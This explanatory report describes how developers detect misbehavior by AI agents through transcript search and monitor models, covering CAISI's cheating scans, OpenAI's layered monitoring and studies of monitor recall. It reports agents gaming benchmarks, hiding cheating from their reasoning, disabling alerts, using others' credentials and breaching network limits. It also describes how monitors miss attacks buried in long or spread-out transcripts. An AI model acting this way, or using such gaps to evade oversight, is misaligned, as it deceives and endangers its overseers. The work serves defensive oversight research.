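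The reviewing models also needed information from outside the transcript. They often couldn't determine whether the agent had solved the task, so CAISI supplied the score. They also mislabeled legitimate solutions as shortcuts, particularly in hacking exercises, where a flag can be hidden in many ways. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. In the end, CAISI asked them roughly whether the agent had obtained the solution to the specific task, or a later version of the code it was meant to repair, and had used it to succeed.

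CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the finished system, in which three models each read the transcript, the list of known kinds of cheating, the examples, the score and the intended solution. They could report cheating that fitted no listed kind as "other". Each model gave a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted a case when the average confidence was at least 5.

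People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, so few of these should be false alarms. But CAISI warns that the system may have missed some cases, and it presents its rates as lower bounds. The similar scanner that Mohl and colleagues tested missed an estimated 30% of cases.

The search also exposed faults in CAISI's instructions. On Cybench, CAISI had never told the models that they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs, so agents that did broke no stated rule. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software through a known vulnerability, the rules banned looking up any additional information, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. CAISI rewrote both sets of rules, and its scanner then produced fewer false alarms.

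### Cheating and faults in tests of agents

The table shows what CAISI found on three benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and a program grades each fix by running tests on it.

| Test | What the agent did | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 of 498 tasks |
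| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | o4-mini: 5 of 498 tasks |
| CVE-Bench | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | Several tasks, across five models |

In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially written request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data. The server stopped responding, and the grading program counted the task as solved.

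Successful lookups were too rare to change the scores much. CAISI reports them in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, but this didn't raise their scores because the grading system restores the original tests before scoring.

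AISI later looked for cheating in hacking tests of five newer models. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ran from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475. These rates can't be compared directly with CAISI's because AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut an agent tries, even if it doesn't work. AISI also found that models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought and did not reliably admit it when asked. A scanner therefore has to examine the tool calls as well as the reasoning, or it would miss many cases.

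Transcript reviews have also turned up faults unrelated to the agent's honesty. CAISI learned that agents had found a Cybench answer that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file. Dubois and colleagues cite an example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across many tests. In that example, an agent got stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors.

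Evaluators can fix many of these faults once they know about them. CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline and to limit internet access in its hacking tests to package installation and approved sites.

### Following one long run with Transect

Docent and Inspect Scout are well suited to answering one question about many runs. Transect, which runs on top of Inspect Scout, is more useful when a reviewer wants to know how a single very long run unfolded.

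Transect numbers each model output as a turn and places everything else on that timeline. Some of its scanners copy recorded facts, such as token use, messages from human operators and the points at which the software replaced earlier material with a summary. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing. The analyst defines these labels beforehand in a file that works for every run of the same kind of test. The built-in scanner for phases of work also includes a "none of the above" option. In the finished report, reviewers can trace a label or event back to the turn it came from.

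An analyst can have one model label the run once, have the same model label it several times, or have several models label it separately. When a single model does the labeling, the analyst can also have the labels with low confidence or low agreement rechecked, along with a small random sample of the rest.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on the research run described in the first section. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. The timeline showed that the agent spent a long opening stretch sorting out permissions and tools, often with the human operator's help. It built and tested detection methods in the middle of the run and spent the last part writing and reviewing the manuscript.

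The scanner detected little work on new ideas. It labeled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis, compared with 56 as reflecting on progress and 27 as interpreting evidence. Working out possible solutions took about 22,000 of the 14.5 million tokens in the breakdown by activity, or 0.15%. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the scanner may have missed them because it gave each output only one main label. In both outputs labeled as forming a hypothesis, the main agent handed the theoretical work to a sub-agent, so some of the thinking may also have happened in sessions that these labels did not cover.

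All five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs, so the labeling was fairly stable, but one model can make the same mistake on every reading. The labeling model had also done the research, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favor their own work when they grade it. Labels that describe activities leave less room for favoritism than quality scores would, but people would still have to label the same outputs to confirm that the model's labels were right.

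Transect also helps a reviewer follow work between sub-agents. In one case, a sub-agent was told to fix five major and four minor problems from a review of the manuscript, and then opened the review. The report leads the reviewer to both events. The reviewer still has to read the sub-agent's later edits to learn whether it fixed the problems. Pilditch and colleagues did not measure whether Transect saves reviewers time or helps them find more.

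### Can search find what nobody thought to ask about?

Developers of these tools often say that search turns up behavior nobody expected. In an example from Transluce, GPT-4o repeatedly failed a task and then began to write nonsense about "chestnut facts", which no reviewer would have thought to search for. But Transluce chose this harmless oddity for a product launch, and we can't infer from it how often the same method would miss a serious problem.

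The wording of the question limits what the search can find. In Docent's missing-file example, the grouping step receives only answers about missing files. If an agent in one of those runs had also switched off a security log, the answer probably wouldn't mention it, and no later step could recover it without returning to the transcript. A reviewer could instead ask the model to describe anything unusual. The answer might then mention the security log, but the model would have to identify it as important among thousands of ordinary events.

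Some searches measure how far a known problem has spread. According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could read a repository's change history, including changes made after the bug they were supposed to fix. CAISI then searched its own transcripts for this behavior and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some runs, though never at the official fix.

Broad questions work better when the reviewing model has something to compare the run with. CAISI sometimes asked its reviewing models to flag any successful solution that differed from the intended one. This can catch a trick that nobody has listed, such as flooding a server with random data. In the Terminal-Bench investigation, Transluce could compare failed runs with another model's successes on the same tasks. Ordinary work often has no reference solution or second attempt. An agent asked to tidy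 a company's files, for example, could do it in many acceptable ways. Reviewers can still compare its actions with the instructions and access rules, but these may not cover a harmful act that nobody foresaw.

Researchers could measure how well search finds unexpected faults by planting some in a set of transcripts and seeing how many of them analysts can find without being told what they are. Giving a model an "other" category is a weaker safeguard against missing such faults. Pilditch and colleagues warn that the model may still force an unfamiliar event into an existing category.

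### How analysts' choices change the results

Two careful analysts can search the same transcripts and reach different results. Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysts choose the judge model, the wording of its instructions, the unit it labels (such as a tool call or a longer chain of actions) and the statistics they apply to the labels. Three reasonable options for each of these four choices give 81 possible analyses. An analyst who tries several and keeps the one whose results look most sensible may report a pattern that the other analyses would not support.

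The definition of refusal in the seven-step guide shows how much a single choice can affect results. In AISI's hacking study, described in the first section, one agent sometimes refused, while others gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable. The agents that gave up might not count as refusing under the guide's first definition, but many of them would under its wider one. Both definitions are defensible, but the agents' ranking could depend on which one is used. CAISI's confidence threshold is a similar choice, since a minimum of 7 instead of 5 could have lowered its counts but not raised them.

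Pilditch and colleagues recommend that analysts settle the labels and definitions before they look at the runs they want to compare. If they need example transcripts to develop the labels, they should test the labels on different ones. Transect does not enforce this separation, so readers have to trust that the analyst maintained it or ask for evidence.

Transect also stores the results, including each model's individual labels. Another researcher can then examine the original analysis without paying for new model calls, which might produce different labels. The report shows where repeated or separate judgments disagree, so readers can see which findings depend on uncertain labels.

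Another check is to replace the category names with neutral codes but keep the definitions. If the model's classifications then change more than they do between ordinary repeat runs, it may be responding to a name like "Falsification" instead of its definition. A model that passes this test could still be applying the definition wrongly.

A reproducible analysis can still miss something because of its settings. By default, Transect's built-in scanner for phases of work gives the judge model up to 300 characters each of an agent's message and reasoning, plus the names of the tools it used. In the invented run from the first section, if the agent's reasoning were hidden, the judge's input would show that the agent had used a file-editing tool but might not show that it had changed the expected total in a test. Anyone who repeated the analysis with the same settings would then miss the edit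 too.

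## How do monitor models check every run?

A monitor model checks every run, either during the work or soon afterwards, whereas a transcript-search tool needs somebody to ask a question. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a person can't practically check 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. But models that reason in ordinary language often state their plans openly in the chain of thought, even in phrases like "Let's hack", and a second model can look for such plans.

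### From a run to a human decision

A typical monitoring system works in five steps:

1. The software that runs the agent sends the transcript to the monitor.
2. The monitor reads the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results, and compares what the agent did with what it was allowed to do.
3. If something looks wrong, the monitor names the kind of misbehavior and rates its severity.
4. Minor cases go into a store for later study, and serious ones go to people.
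5. A person reads the evidence and decides whether to dismiss the alert, investigate further or stop the agent.

The last step needs a person. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a case from the company's internal work in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts. A monitor can report that the alerts were disabled, but a person still has to decide whether the model was careless or the instruction was unclear, because carelessness calls for a change to the model and an unclear instruction may not.

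Severity ratings also depend on the developer's standards. In July 2026, OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated everything it missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines under its owner's name and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. A company that rated this case as serious would have drawn a less favorable conclusion from the same test.

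People can also misjudge an alert. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI reported that something was scanning the research network for open connections. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says responders traced the scan to agents in a hacking test, which were using a software store as an improvised message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The tool had worked, but the alert did not end the discovery delay. A later section describes what happened next.

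### Reading during the run

Whether a monitor reads during a run or afterwards makes little difference if the run lasts a few minutes, but it can matter in a run of several days. Suppose an agent works for three days and copies a password in the second hour. A monitor that waits for the end can't flag the theft for about another 70 hours, and the agent can use the password in that time. A monitor that reads every half hour could flag the theft within about half an hour.

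Long runs may need monitoring more because agents have more time to go wrong. OpenAI studied the agents that attempted ExploitGym, the set of 898 hacking tasks behind the Hugging Face incident, and found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its test environment and eventually join the message board. Difficulty played a part too. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on a task it can't solve keeps working and looking for other ways in, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty.

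Monitoring during the run also lets software intervene. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI redesigned its safeguards after an agent took steps to get past a security scanner. The new safeguards follow the direction of a whole session instead of judging each action alone, and they can pause the session if the agent seems to be bypassing an instruction or a safety boundary.

Some checks happen even earlier, before an action takes effect. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can turn on auto-review, a mode in which a second model first examines any tool call that needs special permission. This can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for each answer, and the review covers only what has happened so far. For example, copying a file to a new folder may look harmless, but the agent might upload that folder an hour later.

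Reading transcripts after the run remains useful because the monitor can see how the work ended, and reviewers can return to old transcripts with new questions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for behavior like that of the agents involved, which it could recognize better in hindsight.

### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors coding agents used inside the company. It said that it sent 99.9% of the agents' traffic to a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and sent the more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes. The behavior it found included attempts to upload files to the public internet and to get around restrictions.

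SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system had by then been operating for five months and had covered tens of millions of runs. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed them. Many of these conversations came from staff deliberately provoking misbehavior to test the system.

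If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in at most one run in 20,000. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to examine each one. The monitor also rarely raised false alarms at this level, since its false positive rate would have been at most 0.005% even if every moderate alert had been wrong. The count doesn't measure how many bad runs the monitor missed, because a monitor that missed most of them would also raise few alerts.

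OpenAI's best evidence on how much its monitor misses is that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported a random sample of 30 bad runs and the monitor had caught them all, its recall would probably be at least 90%, by the rule of three. With 300 reports, the figure would be 99%. But employees don't report at random. They are more likely to notice an agent deleting their files than one quietly reading a password, and the deletion is probably easier for the monitor to detect too. Its recall on less visible misbehavior could be much lower.

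OpenAI's monitoring did not cover 0.1% of runs, mostly from custom or local setups. Out of 20 million runs, that is 20,000. An agent in an unusual setup may also have unusual permissions, so these runs could be riskier than average. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports a later METR estimate that about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. This estimate differs in scope and date from OpenAI's 99.9% figure.

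### Can a model report on its own kind?

Critics objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor that same model. If the model began to scheme, the copy serving as monitor might deliberately fail to report it. Developers monitor agents because they don't fully trust them, but this setup requires them to trust one agent to check another.

A researcher who works on the monitor agreed that this was a concern, but said that several monitors, including older models, read each run, and that the strongest model was still the best choice for the main monitor. Most of the misbehavior OpenAI had seen came from agents that were trying too hard to finish a task, or to seem to finish it. Such an agent has no evident reason to protect an agent in another run.

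The reply is reasonable for the misbehavior OpenAI has found so far, but the objection is about misbehavior it might have missed. Adding monitors helps with that only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad runs. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same bad run only once in 1,000 times. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, because they learned from similar data or because one model helped train another, they could all miss the same 10%.

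Extra monitors can also add false alarms. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs and any one flag alerts a person, three independent monitors produce almost three times as many false alarms as one. A team could instead alert a person only when at least two of the three flag a run. If the monitors' errors were fully independent, this would raise recall to 97% and cut the false positive rate to about 0.0003%. Real monitors would do worse because they read the same transcript and will often flag the same harmless runs. To measure how much worse, a developer would have to plant known misbehavior in a set of runs and count how often the monitors miss the same run.

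### The larger system of October 2026

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident and described the new system on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers all internal Codex traffic, as well as every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks.

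NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the system's four layers. Each layer examines fewer cases than the one before it, but in more depth.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. |
| 1 | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. |
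| 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs events, reads earlier transcripts and can run code to test evidence. |
| 3 | For sensitive work, another investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records. |

The second and third layers help with some of the difficulties of long runs. The investigating agent can read the transcripts as they were before the software summarized them, so it can connect an early rule to a later violation of it. Network logs show what happened even where the transcript is incomplete. Security investigators look for events that need an immediate response, such as an agent that has left its test environment, while alignment investigators look for behavior worth studying.

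For advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic, the model in layer 1 reads the transcript at the end of each turn and whenever the software summarizes the agent's earlier work. An agent can work for a long time before either event occurs, so OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. Urgent security alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the agent's work automatically.

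In November, OpenAI added a faster way to stop agents. Every research job now needs permission from a central service called Control Room each time it asks a model for output. Once a person or a monitoring system decides to stop a job, the service cuts off further output within 35 seconds (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. Together with the planned 30-minute checks and the usual 15 minutes for an alert, the longest wait from misbehavior to shutdown would be about 45 minutes, plus the time people take to decide. In a faster live case in September, the monitors flagged a training run within 15 minutes of the model reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

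NDTV Profit reports that when a monitor flags an attempt during training, OpenAI keeps the attempt in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, because a model that lost rewards for revealing misconduct might learn to conceal its reasoning. Training may therefore continue to reward the misconduct until developers repair the task.

A version of the system also monitors some customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models. It can pause a conversation and notify the customer. Partly for privacy reasons, it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff, so the customer has to provide the human judgment.

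Nearly all these figures come from OpenAI. In November, it agreed to give four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal resources, including its monitoring systems, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI has also called on all developers to monitor their most capable models. The researcher who answered the critics in March had the impression that other laboratories had less coverage and fewer resources for monitoring, but he gave no figures.

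### Why false alarms set the limit

When misbehavior is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents complete 10 million runs, of which one in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 bad runs, but also about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, the review takes about 1,800 hours, or most of a year for one full-time reviewer.

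OpenAI's coding agents produced "tens of millions" of runs in five months. Depending on the exact total, they would have taken between two and a half weeks and two and a half months to produce 10 million. A company with that much traffic would need between 4 and 19 full-time reviewers to keep up. The next table shows how the workload changes with the false positive rate if recall stays at 90%.

| False positive rate | False flags | Precision | Review time at 10 minutes per flag |
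|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.9% | about 16,800 hours |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 8% | about 1,800 hours |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 47% | about 320 hours |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90% | about 170 hours |

Ten minutes is also optimistic for long runs, since it matches the quickest reviews of short transcripts in the first section. A reviewer who has to understand three days of work could easily need an hour. At an hour each, the flags in the second row would take almost 11,000 hours to review.

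A team with a fixed number of reviewers has to limit the flags to what they can read. Suppose it has 300 hours to review these 10 million runs, enough for 1,800 flags. About 900 of those can be false, so the team has to bring the false positive rate down to 0.009%. The simplest way is to raise the monitor's threshold for flagging a run, but then it will also miss some bad runs. If the agents double their output and the team doesn't grow, it has to raise the threshold again and will probably miss a larger share of the misbehavior. The monitor may have rated those extra bad runs as suspicious, but the reviewers don't have time to read them.

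A second automated check can reduce the number of flags people must review, which is the purpose of OpenAI's layers 2 and 3. If an investigating agent examined all 10,900 flags, kept 95% of the correct ones and dismissed 95% of the false ones, people would receive 855 correct flags and 500 false ones. Review would take about 230 hours instead of 1,800, and nearly two thirds of the flags would be correct, but another 45 bad runs would be missed. The 95% rates are guesses, and the second check would do less well if the details that misled the first model also misled the investigator.

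False alarms still limit how OpenAI responds to alerts, even with those layers. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the October system, only alerts from the most advanced training can summon a responder at any hour. Alerts from other work summon people only in working hours, and alerts from internal Codex traffic don't summon anyone. An alert at 5 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. A monitor that reads every half hour is of limited use over that weekend unless software can act on its own. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Each false alarm would then interrupt useful work, so the safeguard also depends on a low false positive rate.

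### The computing cost of reading everything

Monitor models can read far more than people can, but having them read every run is expensive. If 10 million runs average 50,000 tokens each, a monitor has to read 500 billion tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, one reading costs $500,000, plus the cost of any reasoning the monitor writes. Using three monitors would triple the cost. People reading at 250 words a minute would need 25 million hours to read the same runs.

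Checking a run repeatedly increases the amount a monitor has to read. If a monitor checks a run of 1 million tokens after every 100,000 and starts from the beginning each time, it reads 5.5 million tokens. It could read only the new part each time, but it might then miss an edit that breaks a rule set earlier. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's layer 1 receives the same context the agent had when it acted. This limits each reading to the size of the agent's context window. Even so, checking every 30 minutes for three days takes 144 readings, or up to 28.8 million tokens for a single agent with a 200,000-token context window.

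Activation probes are one way to save money. They cost little to run because they use numbers that the agent's model computes anyway. OpenAI sets them to flag generously and sends layer 1 the flagged runs plus a random 5% of the rest. If the probes flagged 10% of runs, layer 1 would read only 14.5% of all runs. A bad run that the probes missed would have only a one-in-20 chance of reaching layer 1, but OpenAI can estimate the probes' recall by counting each bad run found in the random sample as about 20 missed ones. OpenAI skips the probes for its most sensitive work, advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic, and sends all of it straight to layer 1.

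A developer could also use a smaller model as the monitor. OpenAI compared monitors built on three versions of GPT-5.6, and the one based on Sol caught significantly more misbehavior than those based on Terra or Luna. The comparison somewhat favored Sol because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for it. Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many more bad runs the more capable monitor finds for its extra cost.

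## Do automated reviewers miss more as transcripts get longer?

The calculations in the previous section used a fixed recall for each monitor, but recall can fall as transcripts get longer. In one controlled test, three leading language models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless work. Few studies have measured this effect directly, and earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely contain transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens.

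### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can measure what a judge model misses only if they already know what went wrong in each transcript. TRAIL, from May 2025, was an early attempt to label the errors in agent runs. Its annotators recorded each error's location, category, evidence and impact, and a judge model has to match the location and category. Deshpande and colleagues reported that this was difficult for language models.

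TRAIL can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which uses TRAIL to test a newer judging method, reports that the transcripts come from two sources. Some record a group of agents answering research questions, while others record a single agent repairing software. The software transcripts are markedly longer and contain more tool calls. If a judge did worse on them, the cause could be the length, the programming or the different kind of agent.

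The answers in such a benchmark are also uncertain. In *LongRCA Bench*, described in the first section, two trained readers named the same faulty step in only 40% of comparisons. Whether a run contains a particular kind of misbehavior is easier to settle, and newer benchmarks often test that instead.

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested how well six language models detect reward hacking, which means satisfying a test or score without doing the intended task. They combined six public datasets into 5,021 examples and asked each model how likely each response was to be a hack. The table leaves out one of the six models, Grok 4.1 Fast, because its provider withdrew it before the tests were complete.

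| Judge model | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% |

Two of the datasets, TRACE and METR's MALT, consist of agent runs with many tool calls. The first four models in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other datasets, and their recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. A developer who chose a monitor by its overall accuracy would therefore overestimate how much it catches in agent runs.

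Length may explain part of the drop, but Quan and colleagues caution that the tasks, the kinds of misbehavior and the labeling methods also differ. The same four models were 98% to 100% accurate on cases where the model under review tampered with the code that calculated its reward, but only 54% to 72% accurate on a small set where it manipulated the test environment, for example by changing a timeout. Quan and colleagues also excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which is about half the length of the average failed search run in the first section and about one four-hundredth of the 13-million-token research run.

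### Changing only the length

A better test keeps the misbehavior the same and adds harmless material around it. Martin and Roger ran this test on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Classifier Context Rot*. They gave the models instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to monitor transcripts after the fact, and asked for a true-or-false verdict on whether the agent had done anything harmful.

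They made the long transcripts in two ways. For an obvious attack, they took a harmless session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a malicious instruction to one of the agent's commands. The added instruction either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran an unknown program. For a subtler attack, they took a transcript of an agent disabling a firewall from an existing test, MonitorBench, and joined it to harmless Claude Code sessions.

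The increase of 2 to 30 times comes from the firewall test. Its effect on recall depends on the monitor's miss rate in short transcripts. A monitor that missed 2% of attacks in short transcripts would miss 4% at the low end of that range and 60% at the high end. The obvious attacks also became harder to detect, and no model caught all of them in the long transcripts.

The position of the attack also mattered, and detection was worst when the attack was in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a model that answered without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning caught far more, though its recall also fell.

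*Classifier Context Rot* is strong evidence that length alone can reduce recall, because the attack stays the same while the surrounding text grows. Its comparisons between models are weaker. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions until each model wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they did not measure the exact rates, so one model may have caught more attacks simply because it flagged more transcripts. Developers have since released stronger models, which may cope better with long transcripts.

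In a second experiment, longer transcripts made some monitors less accurate but not others. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studied an assistant that serves several customers and might give one customer another's personal details. A monitor can't always recognize such a leak from one transcript, because another customer's address looks like any other address. Xu therefore let each monitor compare two runs of the same request, with another customer's data changed between them, and told it to check whether the answer changed too. As the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven monitors lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved.

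Xu's test was easier in one respect, because the monitors knew which detail to compare. The transcripts were artificial, and the models came from an older group that included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The results still show that an average across models can mislead, because the average fell smoothly with length but no single model followed that pattern. A developer therefore has to test the model it plans to use.

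### Why length hurts

Language models often make poor use of information in a long input, even when the task is simple. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave models simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and kept the difficulty constant as the input grew. Performance still declined, often unevenly.

Something similar seems to explain many of the missed attacks. When Martin and Roger cut off a transcript immediately after an obvious attack, the models could identify it. The models could evidently recognize the action as dangerous but failed to pick it out from the rest of a longer transcript. Reminding them after each tool call to look for malicious actions helped with the obvious attacks, but not with the subtler firewall attack when it had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Catching that attack may also require working out why an action matters.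 More reasoning usually improved recall, but it did not help GPT-5.4 on the firewall test when harmless work came before the attack.

A judge can also be less accurate when it has to answer many questions at once. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly an agent had voiced suspicion that it was being tested. When Claude Opus 5 scored about forty behaviors in one call, its scores for this one averaged a full point below a person's on a ten-point scale. When it scored only this behavior, the gap shrank to 0.15 points. Separate questions cost more, though, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. If each of forty questions wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs and the errors are independent, the judge flags 3.9% of harmless runs.

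Xu's monitors also did better with a more specific question. In the easiest cases, the assistant gave a value of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. Seven models averaged 58.9% accuracy on these cases, where guessing would score 50%. Adding one sentence to ask whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average to 83.8%. Some of a judge's apparent failures therefore happen because it wasn't told what to check.

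The remaining problem is misbehavior that no single passage reveals. Each attack in *Classifier Context Rot* occupied a short stretch of the transcript, and Martin and Roger expect that attacks spread over the whole run could be harder to detect. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread an attack over several code submissions. Monitors still missed it when given more of the history. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes, the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection fell from 93% to 47%.

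### Reading in segments

A monitor can avoid very long inputs by reading a run in segments, but each segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags nothing in a harmless run of 100 segments is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. It therefore flags 9.5% of such runs, almost ten times the highest rate in the previous section's workload table.

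In practice, false alarms are more likely to cluster in the same runs, as the leak detector's did in the section on sampling, so the share of runs with at least one false alarm would be below 9.5%.

The team can raise the threshold for flagging a segment, but the monitor will then miss more bad segments. The table below illustrates this tradeoff for runs with one bad segment. It assumes that at the original threshold the monitor catches 90% of bad segments and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and that its suspicion scores for the two groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

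| Segments per run | Harmless runs flagged at the original threshold | Recall if the team keeps that rate at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 35% |

Real scores won't fit these curves exactly, but a stricter threshold can never catch more bad segments. The loss is smaller when a run contains several of them. A monitor that catches 54% of bad segments has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of three, provided its misses are independent.

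Splitting a run into segments is better than reading it whole only if recall falls quickly enough with length. In the table's example, using ten segments raises the share of missed attacks from 10% to 26%, so reading the whole run is worse only if its length makes misses more than 2.6 times as common. With 100 segments, the break-even point is 4.6 times. In the firewall test, misses became 2 to 30 times as common, a range that includes both break-even points, so the better method could differ between models.

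This comparison assumes that a reviewer can recognize the bad segment without seeing the others. The reviewer can't if the agent breaks a rule that appears only in another segment. The team could attach the original instructions to every segment, but that doesn't help when the user sets the rule halfway through the run. Overlapping segments help only when the rule and the violation are close together.

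The monitor could instead reread the whole transcript as it grows, the costly method described in the previous section. Each new action is then at the end of the text, where the monitor is more likely to notice it. Martin and Roger found that rereading more often improved detection, though each extra reading can also produce a false alarm.

### Reading summaries or extracts

In a layered system, one model summarizes each segment and another judges the summaries. The second model can review the whole run at once, but it depends on the summaries to include the important details. For example, a summary of the invented run in the first section might mention the repair and the passing tests but leave out the edit to the test.

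Very long runs may need more than one layer of summaries. If each layer cuts the text to a twentieth of its length, two layers reduce 13 million tokens to 650,000 and then to 32,500. Suppose each layer keeps the decisive detail 90% of the time and the final judge recognizes it 90% of the time. The system then catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of bad runs, and a better judge can't recover what the summaries left out.

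A model can instead copy out the suspicious passages for a second model to evaluate. Quan and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues in which this sometimes worked better than reading the whole transcript. The second model sees the agent's actual commands, so it can dismiss passages the first model was wrong to flag. But it doesn't see passages the first model left out, so the first model should include borderline ones.

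Removing seemingly unnecessary text from transcripts does not always help. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, became better at telling hacks from honest work, while the stronger Qwen Flash became slightly worse. The reasoning may have distracted the small model but given the stronger one useful evidence.

### Checking a judge against people

Natural misbehavior, unlike a planted attack, has no known correct label, so researchers usually compare a judge's verdicts with labels from people who have not seen those verdicts. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to requests that would shift power, had five annotators label 60 transcripts without knowing which model had answered or what the judge had decided. A judge had labeled half of the transcripts as refusals. *PowerBench* used the same 60 transcripts to choose among six candidate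 judges, so the chosen judge's measured agreement with people may be slightly too high.

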